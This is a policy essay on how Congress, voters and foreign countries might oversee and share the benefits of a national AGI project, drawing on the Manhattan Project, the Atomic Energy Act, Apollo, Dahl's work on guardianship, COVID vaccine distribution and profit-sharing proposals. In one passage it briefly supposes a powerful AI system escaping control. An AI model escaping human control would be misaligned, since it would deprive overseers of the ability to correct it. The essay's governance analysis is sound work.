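Between 1942 and 1945 the US Army developed the atomic bomb under General Leslie Groves. Congress had to approve the money, but hardly any members knew what it was for. In 1944 it authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators recognised, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that the leaders who knew told other members the spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned.

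Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) shows how Congress oversaw the Manhattan Project. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote it to the secretary, Henry Stimson, on 25 February, when the project had cost $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people. The army took the money from two general accounts, one for its Corps of Engineers and one called "Expediting Production". When the second ran short, Patterson appeared before a House subcommittee in closed session. He said that the project was highly secret, that the president had ordered it and that it mattered greatly to winning the war. He refused to answer several questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

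Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military spending, did object. He had tried to visit a year earlier to check rumours of waste, but Patterson had talked him out of it. Now he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel roughly what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him for the time being, and suggested that congressional leaders pick four discreet members to visit the two main sites. Engel had some leverage because the House was about to debate the spending, but the figures Patterson proposed to show him would not explain what the project was for.

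Harry Truman was told even less. As a senator he led a committee investigating waste in war spending, but the War Department refused to let it visit the site at Pasco, Washington, where the army was making plutonium, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Nobody briefed Truman when he became vice-president in January 1945, and he learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died on 12 April. On 23 April, Groves (1945) estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Truman received his full briefing two days later, less than fifteen weeks before the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

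Only the president could realistically have stopped the Manhattan Project. Voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that the project existed, and his running mate, Harry Truman, didn't know either. People working on the project had little more influence than voters. In July 1945 about 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman, by then president, not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but he never saw it.

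The project's secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Soviet agents were passing on secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory before Truman had heard what it was building. Supporters of the secrecy can argue that Germany might otherwise have learned of the bomb, and that most Americans would have agreed not to be told. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% approved of the bombings, but approving afterwards did not give the public any control over the project.

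### The Atomic Energy Commission and its committee

Congress then tried to bring the bomb under civilian and democratic control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the programme from the army to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. Apart from small research facilities, only the Commission could own plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, and it owned all such material produced in the country. This is the closest American precedent for nationalising a whole technology. Private contractors could still run the plants, so officials didn't have to do the engineering themselves.

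The Act divided control among several people.

- The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Sanders's bill uses the same three grounds for members of his AI commission.
- The Commission could make weapons only if the president agreed at least once a year. The president also decided each year how much bomb material to produce.
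- A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber of Congress, handled all legislation on the subject. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".
- Before licensing any civilian use of atomic energy, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days in session to change the law.

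During the war, an official could send Congressman Engel away with just a list of construction costs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it illegal to treat the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that way. Other members of Congress had no such right to information and had to trust the committee's 18 members. The Act also let Congress exempt part of the Atomic Energy Commission's budget from normal accounting and accept the Commission's own certificate for that spending.

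Secrecy still kept important facts from the people who were meant to be in charge. In early 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the Act and now chaired the Joint Committee, complained that Congress did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. It was voting on the size of the air force without knowing how many bombs there were for its planes to carry. The public knew even less. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, explains that officials treated information about building nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it was secret from the start even if it came from unclassified sources. She cites a finding that US nuclear documents take 57 years on average to be declassified, which is too late for voters to hold the officials responsible to account.

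Some of this secrecy protected the government itself rather than keeping information from foreign enemies. In April 1947 a Commission memo told staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Van Buuren describes a general pattern of governments hiding accidents and understating costs. The executive can classify evidence of its own mistakes because it decides what is secret.

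Under the new system, far more people argued over whether to build the hydrogen bomb than had argued over Hiroshima, and some of them were elected, but nearly all of the argument took place in secret. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon pressed hard for the bomb, and Truman decided in favour on 31 January 1950. Most Americans who knew of the debate before Truman's decision had heard about it because a senator let it slip on television.

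McMahon's part in this also shows that an informed committee need not restrain what it oversees. The Joint Committee became one of the most powerful in Congress, and it generally wanted more weapons and more reactors. It lasted until 1977 and encouraged peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted nuclear power and was responsible for its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, partly to separate those jobs. A national AGI project would repeat this mistake if it wrote its own safety rules.

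### The exclusion of Britain and Canada

The Act excluded the countries that had helped build the bomb. British scientists did important theoretical work early in the war, but Britain could not afford its own programme while fighting for survival. It reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every part of the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Canada supplied and refined uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal.

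The Act did not mention either country, but it banned exchanges of information with all other nations, even on industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The maximum penalty for passing on secret data with intent to harm the United States was death. The Senate passed the Act by a unanimous voice vote and the House by 265 to 79, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia. The law gave Congress real power over the bomb but took away what influence the allies had, which shows that a project can become less inclusive even as it becomes more accountable to its own citizens.

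Most of the legislators who passed the McMahon Act in 1946 didn't know that it broke wartime agreements with Britain, because nobody had told Congress about them. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent, and in 1944 they agreed to continue cooperating after the war. Senator McMahon reportedly said later that the law would have been different if he had seen the 1943 agreement. Senators who learned in 1947 that Britain could veto American use of the bomb were appalled, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948.

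Britain responded by building its own bomb, which a small group of ministers decided to do in January 1947 without asking Parliament. Britain tested the weapon in October 1952. Congress had begun to relax the ban in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed the United States to share some restricted data if the president approved and the Joint Committee was informed. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

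Britain's experience is a warning for any country that contributes to an American AGI project relying on a president's promise. Britain had the most important promise in writing, and it lasted less than five years. The founders of MacAskill's nine-country project would be safer with a treaty that Congress had openly approved, though Congress could still override it. They would be safer still if they kept something the United States needed, since Britain had given the Americans most of what it knew by 1946.

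### Apollo

President Kennedy asked a joint session of Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. He warned that it would be very expensive, and said it would be better not to start than to go only halfway. Congress could have refused, but it nearly doubled NASA's budget the next year. By the mid-1960s NASA was spending more than 4% of the federal budget.

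Apollo was public knowledge, and Congress voted on NASA's money eight times between Kennedy's speech and the first landing. Congress did not always approve the full request. For the 1964 budget year, Kennedy asked for about $5.7 billion and got $5.1 billion. Because the money was in NASA's own budget, members who thought it should go to schools or housing could say so in public and vote accordingly.

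Congress's oversight of NASA had its hardest test after a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on 27 January 1967. NASA ran the technical investigation itself, which was a weakness, but Senate and House committees held their own hearings. Senator Walter Mondale had learned of an internal NASA review from 1965 that severely criticised the main contractor. When he asked NASA's administrator, James Webb, about it, Webb seemed not to know what Mondale meant. NASA had kept a damaging document from Congress, and perhaps from Webb, even though the project was open. But Mondale found out within weeks of the fire and could question Webb in public. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no astronauts for 20 months.

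Voters' control was still indirect. The historian Roger Launius found that through most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except around the landing in July 1969, but Congress kept funding it. Public indifference eventually had an effect, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970 as its budget shrank. Apollo was accountable in the same way as ordinary public spending, such as motorways or farm subsidies, and was much more accountable than the Manhattan Project.

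Better institutions were only part of the reason Apollo was open. Kennedy also wanted to impress the world with a victory over the Soviet Union, which he could not do in secret. During the same years, the same Congress paid for spy satellites run by an agency whose existence the United States did not admit until 1992. So a civilian agency and an annual budget are not enough to keep a project open if the government expects to gain from hiding it. Officials who saw AGI mainly as a weapon would want to keep its development secret, as the government did with the satellites.

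### Dahl on guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl spent decades considering whether democracy could cope with nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that secrecy had left very few people making decisions that probably affected more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian leader. He allowed that this might be "a passing adjustment to a novel situation", but his 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that he no longer thought so.

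The book is about guardianship, Plato's idea that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Nuclear weapons seem to offer the best case for it. The subject is technical and mistakes could be fatal, so voters leave it to experts. Secrecy then keeps voters from getting the information they would need to judge the experts' work. A few people end up deciding much as guardians would, even though nobody has abolished democracy.

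Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, an extract from the book published in Spanish, argues that the experts lack the knowledge this role requires because many of the choices are moral, such as how much risk of nuclear war is acceptable to deter an enemy, or whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. Knowing how a missile works does not help anyone answer these questions, and Dahl suspects that long work on such weapons may dull a person's moral sense.

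The experts' technical record did not reassure Dahl either. American planners put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the American missile-warning centre lacked reliable emergency power.

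Dahl's best argument is that experts cannot say which risks a country should take. Suppose one strategy has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but nearly all Americans would die if it failed. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Experts may be able to estimate some of the odds, but which gamble to take depends on how people feel about the worst outcome. Deciding whether to train a more powerful AI system that might cure diseases or escape control is the same kind of choice.

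He also distinguishes delegating authority from giving it up. Voters can take back authority they have delegated, but under true guardianship they could recover it only by revolution. Nuclear planners were delegates in this sense, since Congress could cut their budgets and voters could replace the president. AGI could blur the distinction, because if it replaced the people whose refusal to cooperate now restrains a ruler, voters might be unable to take back the authority they had delegated to the project.

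Dahl did not think every citizen could become an expert. His main remedy was a "minipopulus", a group of perhaps a thousand citizens chosen at random. They would study one issue for up to a year, hear from and question specialists, and announce their conclusions. The group would advise elected legislators, not replace them. He also wanted to use telecommunications to give everyone access to clear information about public issues. Dahl (1987), in *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, described new democratic structures as well within human reach but admitted he could not point to the historical forces likely to create them.

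A minipopulus could suit AGI quite well. A thousand people cannot keep a technical secret, but they could decide how much danger is acceptable or who should get access first without knowing any. An experiment Dahl cites suggests a weakness, though. People chose between two ways of fighting an epidemic expected to kill 600, and most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters reworded the same options, most chose the gamble. The wording swayed sophisticated respondents as readily as naive ones, which counts against relying on experts, but it also means that whoever wrote the minipopulus's briefing papers could influence its answer. The minipopulus would need opposing experts and a way to get documents the project wanted to withhold. A group drawn only from Americans would also leave out everyone else at risk, and van Buuren argues that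 for this reason no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically.

### What carries over to AGI

AGI differs from the bomb in ways that make some of this history less discouraging. Nobody outside government had an atomic bomb in 1942, so the army could hide the whole effort. Private companies already build frontier AI, so a government that took them over could not keep their existence secret. Thousands of people outside the project would understand the technology well enough to ask good questions, unless the government hired nearly all of them or bound them to silence.

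Mass civilian use would also help with oversight. The public never learns how bombs behave, but millions of people use AI models every day, and some would notice a change in what a model refused to do or how it described the president. However, they could test only the models they were allowed to use. A project could release an honest and helpful public model while keeping a far more capable one for intelligence work. Mass use would also make an AI project harder to stop, because workplaces would come to depend on its models. NASA could cancel its last Moon landings without disrupting office work across the country.

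Congress's control over funding is likely to be a weaker check on an AGI project. Engel could worry Patterson, and Congress could trim Kennedy's request, because neither the bomb nor the Moon landing earned any money. An AGI project could fund itself by selling its services. Congress would then have to pass a law to restrain it, which the president could veto, whereas with an annual budget Congress only has to withhold its approval. The project's founding statute could address this by requiring the project to send all its income to the Treasury and request funding every year. Even then, van Buuren's point that approving a budget for arsenals does not mean consenting to a particular use would apply to AGI. Congress could vote to fund a data centre without deciding what the system trained there may do.

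The speed of AI development is the hardest difference to overcome. Congress had eight years to watch Apollo and could correct its course each year. AI developers can train a model, release it and replace it within one budget year, so a system might be obsolete by the time a committee published its report on it. A duty like the 1946 Act's, to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", would be more useful than annual reports. Members and cleared technical staff would need to see test results as they came in, from inspectors who did not work for the project.

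A congressional committee overseeing an AGI project would need the power to withhold approval, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy never had. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the president to approve weapons work every year. An AGI statute could require both the president and the committee to approve each large training run or release before it went ahead. Officials would object that a foreign rival might catch up while the project waited, and they might be right. Congress could limit the delay by setting a short deadline for each decision, perhaps 30 days, but the statute would have to treat a missed deadline as a refusal. Otherwise, a committee that was busy, badly informed or afraid of being blamed for a delay would approve everything by doing nothing.

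## Whether the benefits would cross borders

A congressional committee could give Americans some control over a national AGI project, but the worker in Manila would have no representative on it and own no part of the project. She might still benefit, as most mobile phone users do without owning shares in the companies that make the phones. Bostrom's figure of 95.8% covers people excluded from ownership and influence, not from the benefits. That exclusion would matter less if AGI made nearly everyone much better off regardless of who owned it.

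### Ways to gain without owning the project

| How people abroad could benefit | What US nationalisation would probably do |
|---|---|
| They buy cheap, useful products | Little, if Washington allowed exports and left competitors in place |
| Their governments tax local sales | Leave the tax possible, but make the US government pay it |
| They own shares, directly or through a pension | End this, probably with compensation |
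| They receive aid paid for by AI profits | Give Congress more money to share, but no duty to share it |
| They download open models | End most American releases, but not foreign ones |

A country can tax local sales without permission from the technology's owner. Since June 2025 the Philippines has charged 12% value added tax on digital services that its people buy from foreign companies. If Filipinos spent $1 billion a year on American AI before tax, their government would collect $120 million, though Filipinos would bear part of the tax through higher prices. Taxes aimed at big technology companies are harder to keep in place. Canada dropped one in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the US government would have even more reason to retaliate if the tax reduced its own income.

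Bostrom expects that a host government may restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, and possibly at home too, because the systems could have military uses. Foreign shareholders would still receive part of the profits even if they could not buy the product, though the company would have less to pay out if it lost its foreign customers.

Open models are the hardest benefit to take back, because anyone can copy their published weights and run them without permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI released two open models that August. R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use the full version have to rent chips or pay someone who has them to run it. A government that regarded AGI as a weapon would be unlikely to publish its best model, but it could not withdraw the ones already in circulation.

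Bostrom adds that a private AGI company might offer free tools or education programmes to people who felt left out, because public resentment could lead to a takeover. A government running a national project would have to worry about resentment among its own voters, but much less about resentment abroad.

### How much of an invention's value reaches its users

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and used a model of innovation to estimate how much of the gain from rising productivity became profits above the normal return on capital. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. Innovators captured little of the value at first, and their profits soon shrank as competitors copied them.

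If AGI followed this pattern, the whole dispute over ownership would concern about $2 of every $100 that AGI was worth. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for one country, and it depends on competitors being able to copy. To see what a monopoly could change, suppose an AI service costs almost nothing to run, and its value to different customers is spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. With strong competition, the price falls close to zero, everyone uses the service, and the average person gains $50. A monopolist who has to charge everyone the same would earn most by charging $50. Half the customers would stop using the service and the rest would gain $25 each on average, so customers' total gain would be a quarter of what it was under competition.

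The people who dropped out would mostly be poor, because how much someone will pay depends on how much money they have. A monopolist could keep them as customers by charging less in poor countries. Competing companies already do this. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India, at less than $5 a month, and that October extended it to the Philippines and other Asian countries. A national project might do the same for profit, but elected politicians would have more reason to lower prices at home. Saudi Arabia has long sold petrol to its own people for less than it could get abroad.

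Nationalisation would not itself create a monopoly. If the government took a half stake in the companies, foreigners would probably go on buying the companies' products at much the same prices. The threat to cheap products would come from merging all the companies into one government project.

Cheap products could also harm the worker in Manila. She could use a good AI model as a doctor or tutor, but the companies that hire her call centre could use it to replace her. Nordhaus's figure cannot show whether she would be better off overall, because it measures how the value is divided between producers and customers and leaves out lost wages.

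### Funds built on oil

Alaska and Norway are the usual models for a public AI fund, and both serve their own people. Alaska's Permanent Fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. To qualify, a person must have lived in the state for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay, so Americans who live in other states get nothing. The state's first plan would have paid people more for every year they had lived there since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, and eligible newcomers now get the same amount as long-term residents.

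Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian. It makes no direct payments to individuals, but the government may spend about 3% of it a year on average through the national budget. Foreigners therefore benefit only if parliament decides to spend some of that budget on them.

Norway gives a larger share of its national income in aid than any other main donor. It gave 1.03% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That is probably $5 to $6 billion, or nearly a tenth of the roughly $60 billion that the government may draw from its sovereign wealth fund each year. By Bostrom's measure, an American AGI project would have to share only 4% to 6% of its proceeds with the world to be as equal as open shareholding. Norwegian voters have therefore accepted a larger sacrifice than Americans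 would have to make, but Norway was already unusually generous, and its aid does not legally depend on the fund.

### American aid

American voters, however, recently elected a government that cut foreign aid. US aid fell by 56.9% in real terms in 2025, the largest cut any donor has ever made in one year, according to the OECD's profile of the United States. It came to $29 billion, or 0.09% of national income, down from 0.23% in 2024. The OECD (2026) reported in April that the average for the main donors also fell, from 0.34% to 0.26%. These figures are preliminary.

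The aid percentages are shares of national income, while the 4% to 6% is a share of the project's proceeds. If Congress gave away the same fraction of the project's proceeds as it does of national income, it would share $315 million of the $350 billion a year, or about four cents for each person in the world. That is between 44 and 67 times too little. Even Norway's rate would be about four to six times too low.

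The target looks much easier to meet in dollars. The break-even share of $350 billion is $14 billion to $21 billion, which is less than the United States still gives in foreign aid and less than the roughly $37 billion it cut in 2025. The country can afford that, and Congress has approved larger sums for foreigners before. But one change of president was enough to remove more than half of the aid, and the people abroad who depended on it had no vote on the cut.

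Aid also goes to different people than an equal share would. About 13% of what the main donors counted as aid in 2025 paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Including money from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. The strong reasons for helping Ukraine had as much to do with European security as with poverty. The State Department now describes part of American assistance as strategic investment that serves American interests, and plans to spend 40% of the 2026 budget on the western hemisphere and East Asia.

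A gift aimed at the poor would need to be larger than an equal split to satisfy Bostrom's measure. If only half of the world's people received money, all of them outside the United States, the project would have to give away about 7% to 11% of its proceeds to match the Gini coefficient of open shareholding. The poorest half of humanity would gain much more from this than from an equal split. The coefficient doesn't reflect that benefit because it measures only how shares of the project are distributed, not what else the recipients have.

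The OECD projects that aid from the main donors will fall by a further 5.8% in 2026 and will still be 6.6% below its 2025 level in 2028.

### What happened with COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how rich countries handled a new technology that everyone wanted at once, whereas aid budgets cover only what they give in ordinary years. International bodies had prepared by setting up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them fairly, which 190 countries and territories had joined by the end of 2020.

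The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. Gavi's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023) reports that the first dose supplied through COVAX reached a lower-income country only 39 days later. But about four months after the rollout began, low-income countries had received just 0.2% of the more than 700 million doses given worldwide, while high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received 87%, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. COVAX had expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered 38 million.

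By 20 June 2021, 43% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 0.9% in low-income countries (Figueroa, *Achieving global equity for COVID-19 vaccines*). COVAX had meant to deliver 2 billion doses that year, but *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters* reports that it had shipped 311 million by October. The United States had by then shipped 200 million of the 1.1 billion doses it had promised, though it still had more than a year to deliver the rest.

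Deliveries then sped up. COVAX had distributed slightly more than 1 billion doses by 23 January 2022, according to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*. The total was nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023. By then, 57% of people in the 92 poorer countries it supported had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Judged by the final figures alone, sharing might seem to have worked fairly well.

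Many people died because vaccines reached poorer countries late. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 poorer countries and finds that more than half of the deaths there could have been averted if those countries had vaccinated people as fast as rich ones did. Receiving the same number of doses earlier could have averted between 6% and 50% of deaths. These results depend on the models' assumptions, but they indicate that late help did much less good than early help. A year's delay could matter more with AGI, because the countries that had it first might use it to pull further ahead.

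Private companies owned most of the Covid-19 vaccines that rich countries bought, so the history of those vaccines doesn't show that private ownership protects foreigners. Rich governments signed contracts for the early supply, and several governments banned exports. India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, although a private Indian manufacturer was supposed to supply many of COVAX's doses. State ownership did not always keep vaccines at home either, since China's state-owned Sinopharm sold doses to dozens of countries that year.

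Public funding for COVID-19 vaccines did not guarantee that the public would benefit. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pilkington, Keestra and Hill, 2022) reports that one American agency spent more than $10 billion on developing the vaccines, yet companies kept the patents and decided who could make them. The paper, whose research was funded by campaigns for cheaper medicines, calls on governments to suspend the patents so that factories elsewhere can produce vaccines. Critics respond that patents encourage companies to invent things. A government that owned the patents could have licensed them worldwide, but it might have chosen not to.

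Self-interest was not enough to make rich countries share vaccines. Pilkington and her co-authors cite an estimate that fair access to vaccines would have benefited ten rich economies by as much as $466 billion between 2020 and 2025. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* finds that more sharing could have greatly reduced deaths in poorer countries, with only limited increases in deaths in some donor countries, as long as every country vaccinated its most vulnerable people first. Governments were still slow to share because their own voters wanted protection immediately. American voters who feared losing their jobs to AGI might be just as impatient.

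AI is in one respect easier to share across borders than vaccines, because a million people can use copies of the same model, while a dose given to a Kenyan cannot also go to an American. But each copy needs chips to run, so while chips are scarce, governments could still face demands to serve their own citizens first.

### Who controls access to chips and models

The US government already decides which countries can buy the best AI chips, though it owns none of the companies that develop frontier models. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide rule. The rule left 18 close allies, including Britain and Japan, almost unrestricted and barred sales to China, Russia and other adversaries. Most other countries, including India, the Philippines and Switzerland, could buy only a limited number of advanced chips. The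 rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Its policy on chip sales to China changed several times that year. In April it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier restrictions. By August it had agreed to allow them in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip, if the government received 25%.

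Washington can already block exports, but nationalising the developers would remove an opponent of export bans. Nvidia lobbied hard against the chip controls because it wanted Chinese customers. A private AI developer with millions of subscribers abroad has a similar reason to resist an export ban. The head of a national project would work for the government imposing the ban, and might have little to lose from it.

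In 2025, companies imposed many of the limits on who could use the models themselves. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and in September it extended the ban to companies anywhere that were more than half Chinese-owned. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open model released in April, denied companies and individuals based in the European Union the right to use it directly, though they could use products others had built with it. Some governments also kept out foreign models. In January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In most countries, including the Philippines, ordinary people could still subscribe to the leading American models.

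A limited release is harder to judge. If a developer gives only a few vetted organisations a model that is good at finding security flaws, it shuts out most Americans along with most foreigners. Both can reasonably accept a delay while the vetted organisations repair their software. But a bank in Manila also runs flawed software, and if the developer chose only American partners, criminals might learn to exploit those flaws before the bank could fix them. A national project would probably favour American agencies and allies even more, since protecting them would be part of its job. Such a release should therefore be judged by which organisations the developer vets and how long everyone else has to wait.

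### Promises that somebody could enforce

Since aid and access can both disappear when a government changes its policy, some researchers want developers to commit to sharing their profits before they earn them. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. Signing should be easy while such profits seem unlikely, because the expected cost is small.

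Under an illustrative scale, the company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. With world output at $123.6 trillion, payments would start when yearly profits passed about $124 billion. A company that earned $350 billion would owe $2.3 billion, or 28 cents for each person in the world. With profits of $2 trillion, it would owe about $164 billion, or $20 each. A national project that adopted this scale would reach the 4% to 6% break-even share only when its yearly profits were about $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, so the clause would distribute little unless profits were extreme.

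Somebody must also be able to enforce the contract. If it named a charity as the recipient, the charity could sue in an American court, but the worker in Manila normally could not. The company and the charity might also agree to change the terms. Something close to this happened at OpenAI. In 2019 the company capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and allowed it. The shares are worth a lot at today's valuations, but the non-profit might have received far more under the cap if AGI had made OpenAI many times more valuable, which was the case the cap was designed for.

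Later proposals would share things other than profits. Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a slice of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or give away. This would protect people better than cash if AI became expensive, but whoever ran the data centres could cut off their access. MacAskill's nine-country plan would reserve 10% of the project's shares for outside countries in good standing, under a treaty that the founders could amend.

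A national project would struggle most to bind itself to its promises. Congress could promise foreigners 5% of the proceeds by statute or treaty, but a later Congress could override either. The project could make a stronger commitment by transferring 5% of its shares at the start to an independent fund for the whole world. The Constitution would normally require the government to pay compensation if it took those shares, as it would for private shares. Foreigners would also benefit without each needing money to invest.

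The payments would still be small. If the public's entire $700 billion stake in a single $1.4 trillion company were divided equally among everyone on earth, each share would be worth about $85, and Sanders's 5% rule would pay each person roughly $4 a year. For the worker in Manila, a right to buy the project's products on the same terms as an American company could easily be worth more. Governments already promise equal treatment in trade treaties, but the treaties let them break those promises for reasons of national security, and Washington would be more likely to do so for AGI than for any other product.
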